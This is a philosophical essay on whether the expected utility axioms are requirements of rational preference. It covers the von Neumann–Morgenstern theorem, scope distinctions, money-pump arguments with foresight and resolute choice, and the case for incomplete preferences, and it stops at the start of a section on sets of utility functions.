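# Are the Expected Utility Axioms, Context Independence and Stability Requirements on Rational Preference?

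## What the axioms say and what it would mean for them to be requirements

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs, desires and choices fit together. Economists use it to explain what people buy and save, and philosophers use it to work out what a rational person would do under uncertainty. Both use the concept of preference, a comparative attitude that ranks one option above, below or level with another. A desire need not be comparative. Someone can want tea without comparing it to anything, but if they prefer tea, they prefer it to something else, such as coffee or going without.

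Theorists disagree about what kind of attitude a preference is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers think a preference is a judgement that one option is better or more choiceworthy than another, and that this judgement explains what the agent chooses. Revealed preference theorists, a school of economists, identify preferences with choices or dispositions to choose.

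On either reading, agents in standard theory have very orderly preferences. Some philosophers and economists think that an agent who lacks this order is to that extent irrational. Others think that the order is a convenient modelling assumption, and that real people do nothing wrong when their preferences lack it.

### Five conditions in ordinary economics

Daniel Hausman (2011), in *Preference Axioms and Their Implications*, calls the axioms of ordinal utility theory the core of positive economics, the part of economics that explains and predicts. He also calls them "a fragmentary theory of rationality". Textbooks usually list only completeness and transitivity as axioms, but economists rely on more than these when they use preferences, and Hausman lists five. A person buying a car can illustrate them all.

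1. Completeness. For any two options, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent. The buyer has four cars on a shortlist and can say of each pair which one they would rather have, or that they don't mind.
2. Transitivity. If the agent weakly prefers x to y and y to z, the agent weakly prefers x to z. (To prefer weakly is to prefer or be indifferent.) A buyer who ranks the estate above the hatchback and the hatchback above the van also ranks the estate above the van.
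3. Context independence. The preference between x and y does not vary with the situation or with what else is on offer. If the dealer wheels out a convertible, the buyer still prefers the estate to the hatchback.
4. Stability. Preferences stay largely the same over the period in question. Monday's ranking is still the buyer's ranking on Friday, when they sign.
5. Choice determination. Among the options that the agent knows to be available, the agent chooses one to which they prefer no other. The buyer who knows that they can have the estate, and likes it best, drives home in the estate.

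Buying a car is a kind case, with few options, one setting and a short stretch of time. Elsewhere counterexamples come easily, and economists readily admit them. People settle for something good enough. They like bread better than cereal when there is butter in the house and cereal better than bread when there isn't. (The usual repair for the breakfast case is to treat bread with butter to hand as a different option from bread without it. How far anyone may push that repair is a large question in its own right.)

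Choice determination is the claim that an agent's preferences, together with beliefs and constraints, determine what the agent does. If it is true, preferences must reflect everything that motivates the agent, including moral commitments and loyalties as well as self-interest and enjoyment.

Context independence and stability are seldom stated as numbered axioms, partly because of the notation. A theorist who writes a single symbol, ≽, for "weakly prefers" has already assumed that the same ranking holds for every menu of options and at every time.

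How demanding completeness is depends on what a preference is. If preferences are choices, people satisfy it almost automatically, since a person who faces two options will end up with one of them. It is much more demanding if preferences are judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of comparing two more people in the world learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Many thoughtful people have no judgement about which is better.

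### From a ranking to expected utility

When the set of options is finite, an agent's preferences are complete and transitive if and only if a utility function u can represent them, meaning that u(x) is at least as great as u(y) exactly when the agent weakly prefers x to y. The numbers represent only the order of the options, so any other numbers in the same order would do as well.

Ranking the outcomes is not enough to guide choices under risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with the choice of whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If "dry but carrying an umbrella" has a utility of 5, "wet" 0 and "dry with free hands" 10, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking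 the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so leaving it is now better. For the advice to be stable, the utilities must also reflect how far apart the outcomes are for the agent.

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found a way to measure those distances. They considered preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield outcomes with known probabilities, and added two axioms to completeness and transitivity.

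Independence is the condition that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. For example, if someone prefers an apple to an orange, independence requires them to prefer a 60 per cent chance of an apple to a 60 per cent chance of an orange when both lotteries give a pear otherwise. The pear is equally likely either way, so it should not affect their preference.

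Continuity is the condition that if the agent prefers x to y and y to z, some lottery between x and z is exactly as good as y. Let x be finding ten dollars, y an ordinary afternoon and z death. Many people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, and so accept a slight risk of death for ten dollars, even though they protest that no chance of death, however small, could be worth it.

The theorem is this. For a finite set of outcomes, an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that, for all lotteries L and M,

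L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(x)·u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)·u(x),

where L(x) is the probability that L gives to outcome x, M(x) is the same for M, and each sum runs over all the outcomes. In words, the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility, the average of the utilities of the prizes weighted by their chances. The function u is unique up to positive affine transformation: any other function v that represents the same preferences has the form v(x) = a·u(x) + b, with a greater than zero.

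A holiday example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on decision theory shows how one reads a utility off a preference. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Set u(Cardiff) = 1 and u(Amsterdam) = 0; the theorem leaves those two choices free. Now offer the traveller a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as its prizes, and raise the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and a trip to Bangkok. Suppose this happens at three quarters. Then

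u(Bangkok) = ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = ¾.

An 80 per cent chance of Bangkok, with Amsterdam otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. A traveller who satisfies the axioms will therefore prefer a 65 per cent chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, to that gamble.

Multiplying all the utilities by four and adding one gives the cities scores of 5, 4 and 1 and leaves every comparison between lotteries unchanged. Squaring the utilities instead preserves the order of the cities, but it lowers Bangkok to 9/16 while the lottery that had the same utility as Bangkok stays at ¾. Squaring is therefore not an allowable change of scale. The scale also doesn't permit comparisons between people. Two travellers can agree on every one of these lotteries even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other only considers it the least bad of the three cities.

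Nobody in the debate disputes the mathematics. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, verified the theorem in Lean 4, a program that checks every inference in a proof. The proof also shows what each axiom contributes. Completeness and transitivity guarantee that any finite set of outcomes has a best and a worst. Continuity and independence together guarantee that, for each outcome x, there is exactly one mixture of the best and worst outcomes that the agent finds as good as x. The weight on the best outcome in that mixture is u(x). Independence then allows every prize in a lottery to be replaced by its matching mixture without changing the agent's ranking. Each lottery thus reduces to a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and the probability of the best outcome in that gamble is the lottery's expected utility. Li notes that independence is also the axiom most often criticized.

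Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, although they rarely are outside games of chance. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory does not. Its options are acts, whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. In Savage's example, which Buchak repeats in *Decision Theory*, a cook who breaks a sixth egg into an omelette gets a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and has to throw the whole thing away if it is rotten. Savage derived both a utility function and a probability function from preferences among acts, using a longer list of axioms. On the usual interpretation, the probabilities measure the agent's degrees of belief. The theory's sure-thing principle, a close relative of Independence, requires an agent comparing two acts to ignore the states in which they have the same outcome.

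### Describing, interpreting and judging

Buchak distinguishes three purposes that the same set of axioms can serve. Suppose a woman normally takes her umbrella when the forecast puts the chance of rain at 50 per cent or more. One morning she thinks rain is almost certain but leaves it at home.

A psychologist or economist who uses the theory to describe how people choose wants to predict such behaviour. If lapses like hers follow a pattern, the model should include it, and if expected utility theory cannot accommodate the pattern, that counts against it as a description. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory, an alternative model of people's actual choices among gambles, for this reason.

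Others use the theory to interpret the woman's actions and infer what she believes and wants. This project goes back to Frank Ramsey's attempt in 1926 to measure degrees of belief through preferences. The interpreter assumes that she roughly conforms to the axioms, looks for the coherent set of preferences closest to her actual ones, and concludes that she dislikes getting wet and was careless that morning. The interpreter gives up on making sense of her only when no coherent set comes close to her actual preferences.

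The normative use of the axioms is to judge whether she went wrong by her own standards, and a survey of what most people do with their umbrellas does not answer that question. Evidence that people violate the axioms counts directly against a descriptive theory but at most indirectly against a normative one, for instance if they see nothing to correct once someone has pointed out the violation.

It is in this normative use that the axioms might be requirements.

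### What a requirement on preference could be

Philosophers distinguish substantive from structural irrationality. A man who stakes his life savings on a horse is substantively irrational because he ignores strong reasons against doing so. Structural irrationality is a clash between attitudes, as when a woman intends to go to medical school, believes that she must sit the entrance exam to get in, and does not intend to sit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) lists some marks of structural irrationality. It usually lies in a combination of attitudes rather than in any one of them. An observer can spot it without knowing the agent's circumstances or judging which attitude is mistaken, and it hardly matters what the attitudes are about.

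One of the encyclopedia's examples is preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The reader can see that something is wrong with these preferences without knowing what A, B and C are. The axioms are all structural in this sense, so a person who consistently sought out pain could satisfy every one of them. Followers of David Hume think this is right, since on their view no ultimate desire is contrary to reason. Anti-Humeans, as Mamou explains, want rationality to rule out some preferences because of their content as well.

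In *A Broomean Model of Rationality and Reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2019) sort structural requirements into consistency, completeness and closedness requirements. A consistency requirement, such as a ban on cyclical preferences, forbids holding certain attitudes together. A closedness requirement, such as transitivity, demands a further attitude from anyone who already holds certain others. A completeness requirement demands that the agent hold some attitude on a matter, even where they have formed none. It is much less obvious that rationality could require this. Someone who has never compared two careers has no conflicting attitudes to resolve, and many philosophers hold that rationality governs only the judgements people actually make.

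The requirement could also fall on either preferences or choices. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes expected utility theory as a structural requirement on preferences over prospects (lotteries). If someone with cyclical preferences makes a choice that is sensible given those preferences, then on Gustafsson's account the fault lies in the preferences. Choice determination is the exception among the conditions here because it concerns whether choices match preferences, and someone with faultless preferences could still fail to act on them.

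Then there is the matter of what the agent must do about a violation, where philosophers speak of narrow and wide scope. Transitivity has two readings:

- Narrow scope: if you prefer x to y and y to z, then rationality requires you to prefer x to z.
- Wide scope: rationality requires that, if you prefer x to y and y to z, you prefer x to z.

The narrow and wide readings sound alike, but the word "requires" governs different things in each. Suppose a man prefers putting his savings on a horse to buying shares, and prefers shares to a deposit account, yet prefers the deposit account to the horse. On the narrow reading, his first two preferences require him to prefer the horse to the deposit account. On the wide reading, he must only avoid holding all three preferences together. He can comply by coming to prefer the horse to the deposit account or by giving up either of his first two preferences,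 which seems more sensible.

Defenders of narrow scope object that the wide reading treats all ways of resolving a conflict between attitudes as equally good, when some are better than others. Their usual example is a person who believes they ought to do something but doesn't intend to do it. Forming the intention because of the belief seems rational in a way that dropping the belief because the intention is missing does not. The objection has some force in this case, because the belief is the natural basis for the intention. It has less force for transitivity, because there is no obvious reason to keep one of the man's three preferences rather than another. The wide reading therefore seems more natural for axioms on preference.

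The slogan "maximise expected utility" has the same ambiguity. Buchak distinguishes "given your utility function, maximise its expectation" from "be such that there is a utility function whose expectation you maximise". Only the second, wide-scope version is equivalent to obeying the axioms. The first, narrow-scope version presupposes that the agent has utilities, perhaps strengths of desire, which exist even when their preferences fail to match them. Early decision theory used the narrow version and took money as the thing to maximise. Most theorists now favour the wide version and take utilities to be defined by preferences. The shift matters because coherent preferences cannot misrepresent utilities that are defined by them.

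Fink reports in *The Property of Rationality* that John Broome, who has done much to develop the wide-scope view, holds that the choice of scope makes no difference to who counts as fully rational. An agent who violates no requirement on one reading violates none on the other. The readings differ on what agents who do violate a requirement should do about it.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem alone does not show that a rational agent maximises expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on rational choice, following the philosopher Lyle Zynda, divides the argument for that conclusion into three premises. The Rationality Condition is that the axioms of expected utility are the axioms of rational preference. Representability is that anyone who obeys them can be represented as maximising expected utility. The Reality Condition is that anyone who can be represented in this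 way really has the corresponding beliefs and prefers acts with higher expected utility.

Theorems establish only Representability. Geologists rank minerals on Mohs' scale of hardness by which ones scratch which, and the scale works because harder minerals scratch softer ones and not the reverse. If somebody found three minerals that scratched one another in a circle, the scale would not apply to them, but no one would say the minerals were at fault. Similarly, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem establishes that an agent who violates an axiom has no expected-utility representation. Concluding that the agent is at fault requires a separate reason to think that preferences, unlike minerals, ought to fit their scale. *Why MEU?*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, also concludes that the argument is incomplete until someone explains why the axioms are requirements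 of rationality.

The Reality Condition also needs its own defence. If an agent can be represented as an expected utility maximiser whose degrees of belief obey the probability axioms, the same agent can also be represented as following a different rule with degrees of belief that violate those axioms. Both descriptions fit the same preferences, so the preferences alone don't determine which is true of the agent.

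The axioms also leave open how outcomes should be described. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) deals with decision-makers who care about what would have happened had they acted otherwise, such as a doctor who minds a patient's death more if the other treatment would have saved the patient. Critics had charged that such preferences violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. They can if outcomes include only what actually happens, but the same preferences satisfy all four axioms if each outcome also includes what would have happened under the alternatives. The theorem holds whichever description the theorist uses. Yet without some limit on the descriptions, the axioms would forbid nothing and so would hardly be norms, since one could always reconcile a pair of preferences that violates them by treating one option as two.

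So the case for the axioms has to come from outside the mathematics, and views on it differ. Gustafsson holds that rationality does require them, because agents who violate them can end up paying for something they could have kept for free. Others would drop completeness and keep the rest. According to *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025), Robert Aumann explored this option in 1962 because completeness seemed too strong as a description of economic behaviour. Critics of independence think that a rational agent may care about how a gamble's outcomes are spread as well as about their average. In *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, Baumann (2022) holds that rationality requires even transitivity only in some cases. Another view is that preferences should follow the agent's own desires and reasons, whether or not the result is coherent. On the most deflationary view, the axioms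 are idealisations that are useful in models of choice but are not requirements on anyone's preferences.

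## The view that rationality requires the axioms

Savage defended the axioms by comparing them to logic. Logic is a crude description of how people think, since anyone who believed everything that follows from the axioms of mathematics could state the ten-thousandth digit of π on demand. Its main value is that people can use it to find and remove contradictions among their beliefs. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, wanted to use the axioms of preference in the same way, "to police my own decisions for consistency".

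Savage imagined a critic who rarely makes mistakes in logic but openly violates the axioms, and who thinks it more sensible to follow personal taste than somebody else's theory. He admitted that he could not refute such a person and could only describe his own experience. When he notices that he has preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he feels uncomfortable, much as he does when he finds that some of his beliefs contradict each other. He has no difficulty reversing one of the three preferences. In fact, when he looks at them side by side, he finds that he no longer holds at least one of them.

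The comparison with logic supports some axioms better than others. A cycle of preferences looks like a contradiction, but the comparison gives little support to completeness, because a person can be logically consistent without having an opinion on every proposition. Savage was somewhat tempted to let pairs of acts be incomparable, which would reflect people's feelings of indecision, but he guessed that the resulting theory would be much less powerful and hardly more realistic.

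The argument also depends on other people sharing Savage's discomfort, and persuading someone who sees the cycle and feels none would take a different argument. Savage felt it himself. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, point out that he corrected his first answers to a choice problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais to bring them into line with the axioms. But Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, objects that Savage's case relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted, so that nobody can defend it without looking at how people actually choose.

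### A simple money pump

In the best-known argument of this kind, an agent's own preferences lead to a loss by the agent's own standards. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the original example in 1955, in which a man is choosing between three university posts. A is a full professorship, B is an associate professorship with ten per cent more pay than A, and C is an assistant professorship with twenty per cent more pay than A. He prefers A to B and B to C because he cares more about rank than about a small difference in pay. But he prefers C to A because the difference in pay between them is large.

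Suppose the man holds the contract for A and the dean charges £1 for each exchange. The man pays £1 to exchange A for C, another to exchange C for B, and another to exchange B for A. He now has the contract he started with and is £3 poorer, and the dean can offer him the same exchanges again.

A money-pump argument for an axiom tries to show that an otherwise rational agent who violates it would, in some possible situation, pay for something they could have kept for free. The payment can be in anything the agent cares about, since, as Gustafsson notes, losing money isn't irrational if you don't care about having more of it. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one option to another prefers it by some margin and would give up at least a little to get it, so the dean could charge a penny if £1 were too much for the man.

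The agent must also know the whole series of offers in advance, because losing money to someone who knows more than you is not a sign of irrationality. But as Frederic Schick pointed out in 1986, this condition creates a problem for the simple pump. An agent who knows what is coming can use backward induction, working out what they would do at the last offer, taking that as given, and reasoning back to the first.

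- At the last offer he would hold B and have paid £2. He prefers A to B, so he would pay another £1 to get A back.
- At the second offer, accepting B therefore means ending up with A and £3 poorer. Refusing means keeping C and being £1 poorer. He prefers C to A, so he would refuse.
- At the first offer, accepting therefore means getting C for £1, and refusing means keeping A. He accepts.

He ends up with C for £1. This is an ordinary purchase, since he prefers C to A and could not have had C for free. He still has his cyclic preferences, but the dean cannot get any more money from him.

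### Pumps that work despite foresight

Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, gets round Schick's point by having the dean make up to three offers and repeat any offer that the man rejects. Suppose that exchanging B for A costs the man £1 and the other exchanges are free. Once he has accepted C, he can't keep it by refusing B, because the dean will offer B again and he will take it. If he refuses C at the start, the dean offers it again, and he goes on from C to B. A refusal at any stage therefore leaves him with B. He prefers A less £1 to B, so he accepts all three exchanges and pays £1 to get back A, which he had at the start.

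This pump has a weakness of its own. Backward induction requires the man to predict what he would do at every point in the series, including points that he could reach only by choosing irrationally. Why should he trust himself to be rational there? If he has already made one foolish choice, he may have grounds to expect another, and with different predictions the pump can fail. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this by asking for the money first. The man again starts with A, and the dean's offers are these:

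1. Pay £1 now and keep A, with no more offers.
2. If the man refuses to pay, exchange A for B for free, with no more offers.
3. If he refuses that too, exchange A for C for free.

He could keep A for nothing by refusing three times. But he would accept C at the third offer, because he prefers it to A. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between B and C, and he would take B. So the first offer is a choice between A less £1 and B. He prefers A less £1, so he pays.

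The advantage of this "upfront" pump is that the recommended choice ends the series, so we can defend it without assuming anything about how the man would behave after a mistake. Suppose that he could reach the third offer without having chosen irrationally. He would then still be rational and would take C. Knowing this at the second offer, he would have been irrational to refuse B, which contradicts the supposition. So at least one of the first two refusals is irrational. Now suppose that he could rationally refuse the first offer. Then refusing the second would be irrational, and he would take B. But if he knows that he will take B, it is irrational to refuse to pay £1, so he cannot rationally refuse the first offer after all.

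In *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*, Gustafsson (2024) retells the whole exchange in one-syllable words and complains that the point has not quite caught on. The loss need not be small, because if adding the same small sum to every option does not change the cycle, Gustafsson can extend the series so that the agent pays more than $1,000,000 to keep A.

The upfront pump doesn't work on a man with no foresight. If he treats each offer as though it were the last, he refuses to pay for A, refuses to exchange A for B, and then exchanges A for C, so the dean's offers leave him better off. The simple pump works on him, while the upfront pump works on a man who looks ahead, so an exploiter needs to know which of them he is dealing with. In a later article in *Mind*, Gustafsson presents a "universal" money pump, a single set of offers meant to exploit agents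 with cyclic preferences whether they are short-sighted, naive about their own future choices, or able to look ahead.

Arif Ahmed has suggested another response, which he calls self-regulation. A self-regulating agent avoids, where possible, any option that might lead to a result they would not pick if they could choose directly among all the results. The man would not pick A less £1 when he could have A, so he refuses the dean's first offer. Gustafsson thinks the argument from contradiction still applies to this man, and also designs a pump aimed at him.

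This time the man holds a ticket that gives him A, B or C with equal chances. Before the draw, the dean offers to leave him alone for £1. If he refuses, the dean waits for the draw and then offers him, for £2, the post he prefers to the one he has drawn: C if he has A, A if he has B, and B if he has C. Assume that each of these preferences is worth more than £2 to him. He will then accept the offer whatever he draws, so refusing to pay £1 leaves him with equal chances of A, B and C, less £2. Paying leaves him with the same chances, less £1. Self-regulation can't help, because he would pick neither of these if he could keep the ticket for free. So he pays the £1. I find it hard to think of a plainer illustration of what is odd about a cycle than his willingness to pay to change every possible result of the draw when the changes leave his chances of each post the same.

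### From cycles to transitivity

Transitivity rules out more than cyclic preferences. Gustafsson describes someone who drinks coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar and cares only about the taste. She cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, so she is indifferent in both cases. But she can taste the difference between one and three, and she prefers three. Her preferences are not cyclic, but they violate transitivity, because she finds one lump as good as two and two as good as three, yet does not find one as good as three.

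The upfront pump does not work on her as it stands, because it needs a strict preference at every step. Gustafsson breaks her ties with small charges. Suppose she would pay more than 2p to have three lumps instead of one. Then she prefers three lumps less 2p to one lump. She is indifferent between two lumps and three, so the smaller charge should make her prefer two lumps less 1p to three lumps less 2p. She is also indifferent between one lump and two, so she should prefer one lump to two lumps less 1p. These preferences form a cycle, so the upfront pump applies.

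The weak step is the assumption that a small charge always turns indifference into a preference. Gustafsson admits that this is a special case of transitivity. Someone might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and still be indifferent if the Boston trip costs $1. Gustafsson replies that such indifference behaves just like a preferential gap, and that a variant of the money pump for incomplete preferences would exploit it.

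There is also a way to derive the cycle without small charges. Suppose that the coffee drinker will draw a red, white or blue ball, and that her cup depends on the colour:

| | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| Gamble 2 | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| Gamble 3 | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

Gamble 1 gives her a better cup than gamble 2 if the ball is red and an equally good one otherwise. According to a dominance principle, one gamble is better than another if it is at least as good whatever happens and better in some case that might arise. The principle therefore requires her to prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 and, by the same reasoning, gamble 2 to gamble 3 and gamble 3 to gamble 1. The principle is attractive, but she could question it here. If the colours are equally likely, all three gambles give her the same chances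 of the same cups, and she might take that as a reason to be indifferent between them.

Neither method covers every violation of transitivity. An agent might weakly prefer x to y and y to z but have a preferential gap between x and z. Gustafsson has to rely on the separate money pump for completeness to rule this out, so his argument for transitivity presupposes completeness. His arguments against cycles of strict preferences, and against cycles that contain ties but at least one strict preference, don't presuppose it. People who reject completeness would therefore still have to answer both of those arguments.

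Gustafsson finds the money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence compelling. But the argument for independence presupposes completeness and transitivity, and the argument for continuity presupposes all three other axioms. If the argument for completeness fails, so does the case for expected utility theory as a whole, although the case against cyclic preferences still holds.

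For continuity, Gustafsson offers only something close to a money pump. Someone who would not risk death for ten dollars at any odds will pay some fixed sum to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of death, and the same sum to remove a one-in-a-trillion risk. An exploiter can collect the money while giving up almost nothing. But she does get a slightly lower risk of death, so she has not paid for what she already had. To show that she is irrational, Gustafsson needs the further premise that it is irrational to pay a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small improvement in one's chances, and he concedes that this may be less plausible. Some agents who violate continuity cannot be led into a sure loss. One example is an agent who satisfies the other three axioms but compares gambles by their chances of the worst outcome, looking at the next worst only to break a tie.

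### Whether the loss shows irrationality

Few people will ever meet a dean like this one, and Gustafsson does not claim otherwise. The argument relies heavily on the premise that if preferences would force someone to choose irrationally in some possible situation, it is irrational to have them in any situation. Otherwise people's rationality would depend on whom they happened to meet. Similarly, two beliefs can contradict each other even if nobody ever asks about them. But someone who thinks rationality is about coping well with the situations people actually face has little reason to accept the argument's premise.

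Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig observed in 2016 that real people do not keep paying exploiters indefinitely. Gustafsson readily agrees. If people stop paying because they change one of their preferences, they have learned what the argument is meant to show. It would be more worrying if otherwise rational people kept their cyclic preferences and kept paying.

Other critics think the loss shows at most that cyclic preferences are imprudent. Halstead objects that bad practical results need not be a sign of irrationality, and Derek Parfit objects that cyclic preferences might have good effects too. On Gustafsson's account, however, the argument does not weigh up effects. It relies on the man foreseeing the loss and counting it as a loss himself. Paying the dean £1 is sensible given his preferences, so the fault lies in those preferences. Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily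 Diachronic*, similarly reads Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes as using the bribes in the original example to illustrate an inconsistency that would exist without them.

This reply requires a distinction between exploitation and other avoidable losses. Suppose the dean offers the man some money, then a larger sum in its place, and so on without end. He can stop at any point and keep what he has, but if he accepts every offer, he must give it all back and pay a fee. Wherever he stops, he could have had more. Anyone who prefers more money to less would face the same problem, and that preference is clearly rational. Gustafsson therefore treats paying an exploiter for something one could have kept as a sign of irrationality, but not passing up a sure gain. A man with foresight can avoid the fee, because if rationality required him to accept every offer, he would see at the start that accepting leads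 to the fee, and would refuse. Without this distinction, the argument would imply that everyone who prefers more money to less is irrational. But a critic can fairly ask why it matters so much that somebody else profits, when the man is £1 worse off either way.

### Preferences at one time and choices over time

A person can have cyclic preferences at a single moment, but the pump requires a series of choices. Brian Hedden compares this series to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose rationally and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Perhaps the man's earlier and later selves also choose rationally and lose £1 between them. Gustafsson replies that the prisoners fail to cooperate because they want different things. The man wants the same things throughout and knows at each step what he has already chosen, so he ought to be able to coordinate with himself.

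In 2013 Gustafsson tried to remove time from the argument. If the dean offers A, B and C all at once, the man will prefer another post to whichever one he picks. Piper argues that this version fails because a single choice can only reveal which post the man likes best, and to have a cycle he must have compared the posts on several earlier occasions. Piper agrees that cycles are irrational but concludes that they can arise only over time, so foresight and planning remain relevant answers to the pump. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, objects that the single-choice version assumes the man's preferences between pairs of posts carry over to a choice among all three, and they might not.

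Piper's argument assumes that choices determine preferences. If preferences are judgements, the man can make all three judgements at once, as Savage did when he looked at his own cycle. Levy's criticism does not need that assumption, but it applies only to the single-choice version. In the upfront pump, every step amounts to a comparison between two options. The man makes his choices one after another, but his preferences stay the same throughout, so the choices expose a problem in preferences he has from the start.

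### Making a plan and keeping to it

Edward McClennen thought the man could decide at the outset to refuse all the dean's offers and then do so, keeping A for free. McClennen called this resolute choice. A contributor to *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, applies the same idea to pizza. Someone who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions can refuse to trade with anyone who is trying to exploit them.

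Resolute choice conflicts with what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, the premise that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still bring about from that point on. For McClennen, the agent's earlier plan matters too. Gustafsson responds by asking what happens at the third offer of the upfront pump, when the man holds A, prefers C and can have C for free.

He might refuse C even though he prefers it. But if his preferences already reflect everything he cares about, including his plans, it is hard to see how refusing it could be rational. David Gauthier answers that keeping to the plan still leaves the man better off than if he had never made it. This may be true, but by the third offer he has already made the plan, and he can still choose C, which he prefers.

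Alternatively, making the plan might change his preferences, so that he no longer prefers C to A. He then escapes the pump by giving up his cyclic preferences, which is what the argument is meant to show he should do. Or the plan might make him unable to accept C, as Odysseus was unable to follow the Sirens once he was tied to the mast. But people can usually break their plans. And if the man can bind himself in this way, he has an option that was not part of the original problem, and the dean could charge him for it.

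A more promising idea is that the man cares about keeping to his plan, or about not being exploited. Then at the third offer he is choosing between keeping A while honouring his plan and taking C while breaking it, and he may well prefer the former. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care about these things for their own sake. The man's reasons for making the plan no longer apply by the third offer, and once he can no longer keep A for free, the lost opportunity is a sunk cost.

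Gustafsson acknowledges that this is a substantive restriction on what people may rationally prefer and goes beyond purely formal decision theory. The concession is significant because acyclicity is supposed to be a structural requirement, but the argument for it depends on a claim about what is worth caring about. Someone who values keeping promises to themselves will probably reject that claim.

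Gustafsson also considers a milder form of resolve, on which agents keep to a plan unless they prefer to depart from it. This does not help the man, because he prefers C at the third offer. But it would help someone with a preferential gap between keeping to the plan and departing from it, and if rationality required this kind of resolve, the pump for completeness would fail. Gustafsson replies that if an agent does not prefer to keep to the plan, abandoning it does not seem irrational.

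## The view that preferences may be incomplete

Gustafsson's case for expected utility theory rests on completeness, which requires a rational agent to be able to rank any two lotteries. Decision theorists have found this axiom the hardest to defend. Robert Aumann doubted that it describes actual behaviour, and he also wrote in 1962 that "we find it hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". Lederman (2023) starts from this remark in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*. According to Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves saw that it was unrealistic to suppose that people can always compare their options. *Choices without preferences* (2025), in *Psychological Review*, describes the axiom as "neither normatively compelling nor psychologically plausible".

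Everybody agrees that people are sometimes undecided because they lack time or information. Those who reject completeness as a norm think that even someone who knows the relevant facts and has thought carefully about them may have a preferential gap, meaning that they neither prefer one of two options to the other nor are indifferent between them. On this view, nothing is wrong with that person's preferences.

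### Two careers and £1,000

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility describes a woman choosing between a career in the army and a career as a priest. After long thought, she prefers neither. She might be indifferent between them, as most people are between two £20 notes. If you are indifferent between the notes, adding a penny to one is enough to make you prefer it. Now suppose the army raises its salary by £1,000 a year. She would rather have the army career with the extra money than without it, but she still doesn't prefer it to the priesthood.

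Call the army career A, the same career with £1,000 more A+, and the priesthood B. The small-improvement argument then runs as follows:

1. She does not prefer A to B or B to A.
2. She prefers A+ to A.
3. She does not prefer A+ to B.
4. If she were indifferent between A and B, then by transitivity she would prefer A+ to B.
5. So she is not indifferent between A and B, and she has a preferential gap.

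The fourth step relies on transitivity, so a defender of completeness could give up transitivity instead. If "indifferent" means "preferring neither", the agent is indifferent between A and B and between B and A+, yet prefers A+ to A. The encyclopedia's entry points out that the case therefore counts against completeness or against transitivity, depending on the definition of indifference. On either definition, the agent violates one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

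She can still choose sensibly by taking either A+ or B, since she prefers nothing on offer to either. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) worked out exactly which conditions on rational choice such arguments need to reveal incompleteness. They found that the arguments need not create a problem for the possibility of rational choice, and arguably do so only if the underlying preferences are complete.

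Another way to save completeness is to say that she does prefer one of the careers, or is exactly indifferent, but cannot tell which. She could then give each possibility a probability and maximise expected utility, as in any other choice under uncertainty. Each career would have a definite expected utility, and if the two were equal, an extra £1,000 would decide between them. So on this view her continued indecision is a mistake. It is also hard to say what her hidden preference would consist in. If a preference is a judgement that one option is better, and she sincerely denies having made any such judgement, something else has to make it true that she prefers the army. Some apparent gaps in preference are surely unfinished thinking, but it would be surprising if all of them were. Johanna Thoma has an account of when a gap is real.

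Two other interpretations take her indecision at face value. Some philosophers think it is indeterminate which career she prefers, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald. Ruth Chang thinks two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. On Chang's view, the woman can compare the careers even though neither is better and they are not equally good.

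### A set of utility functions

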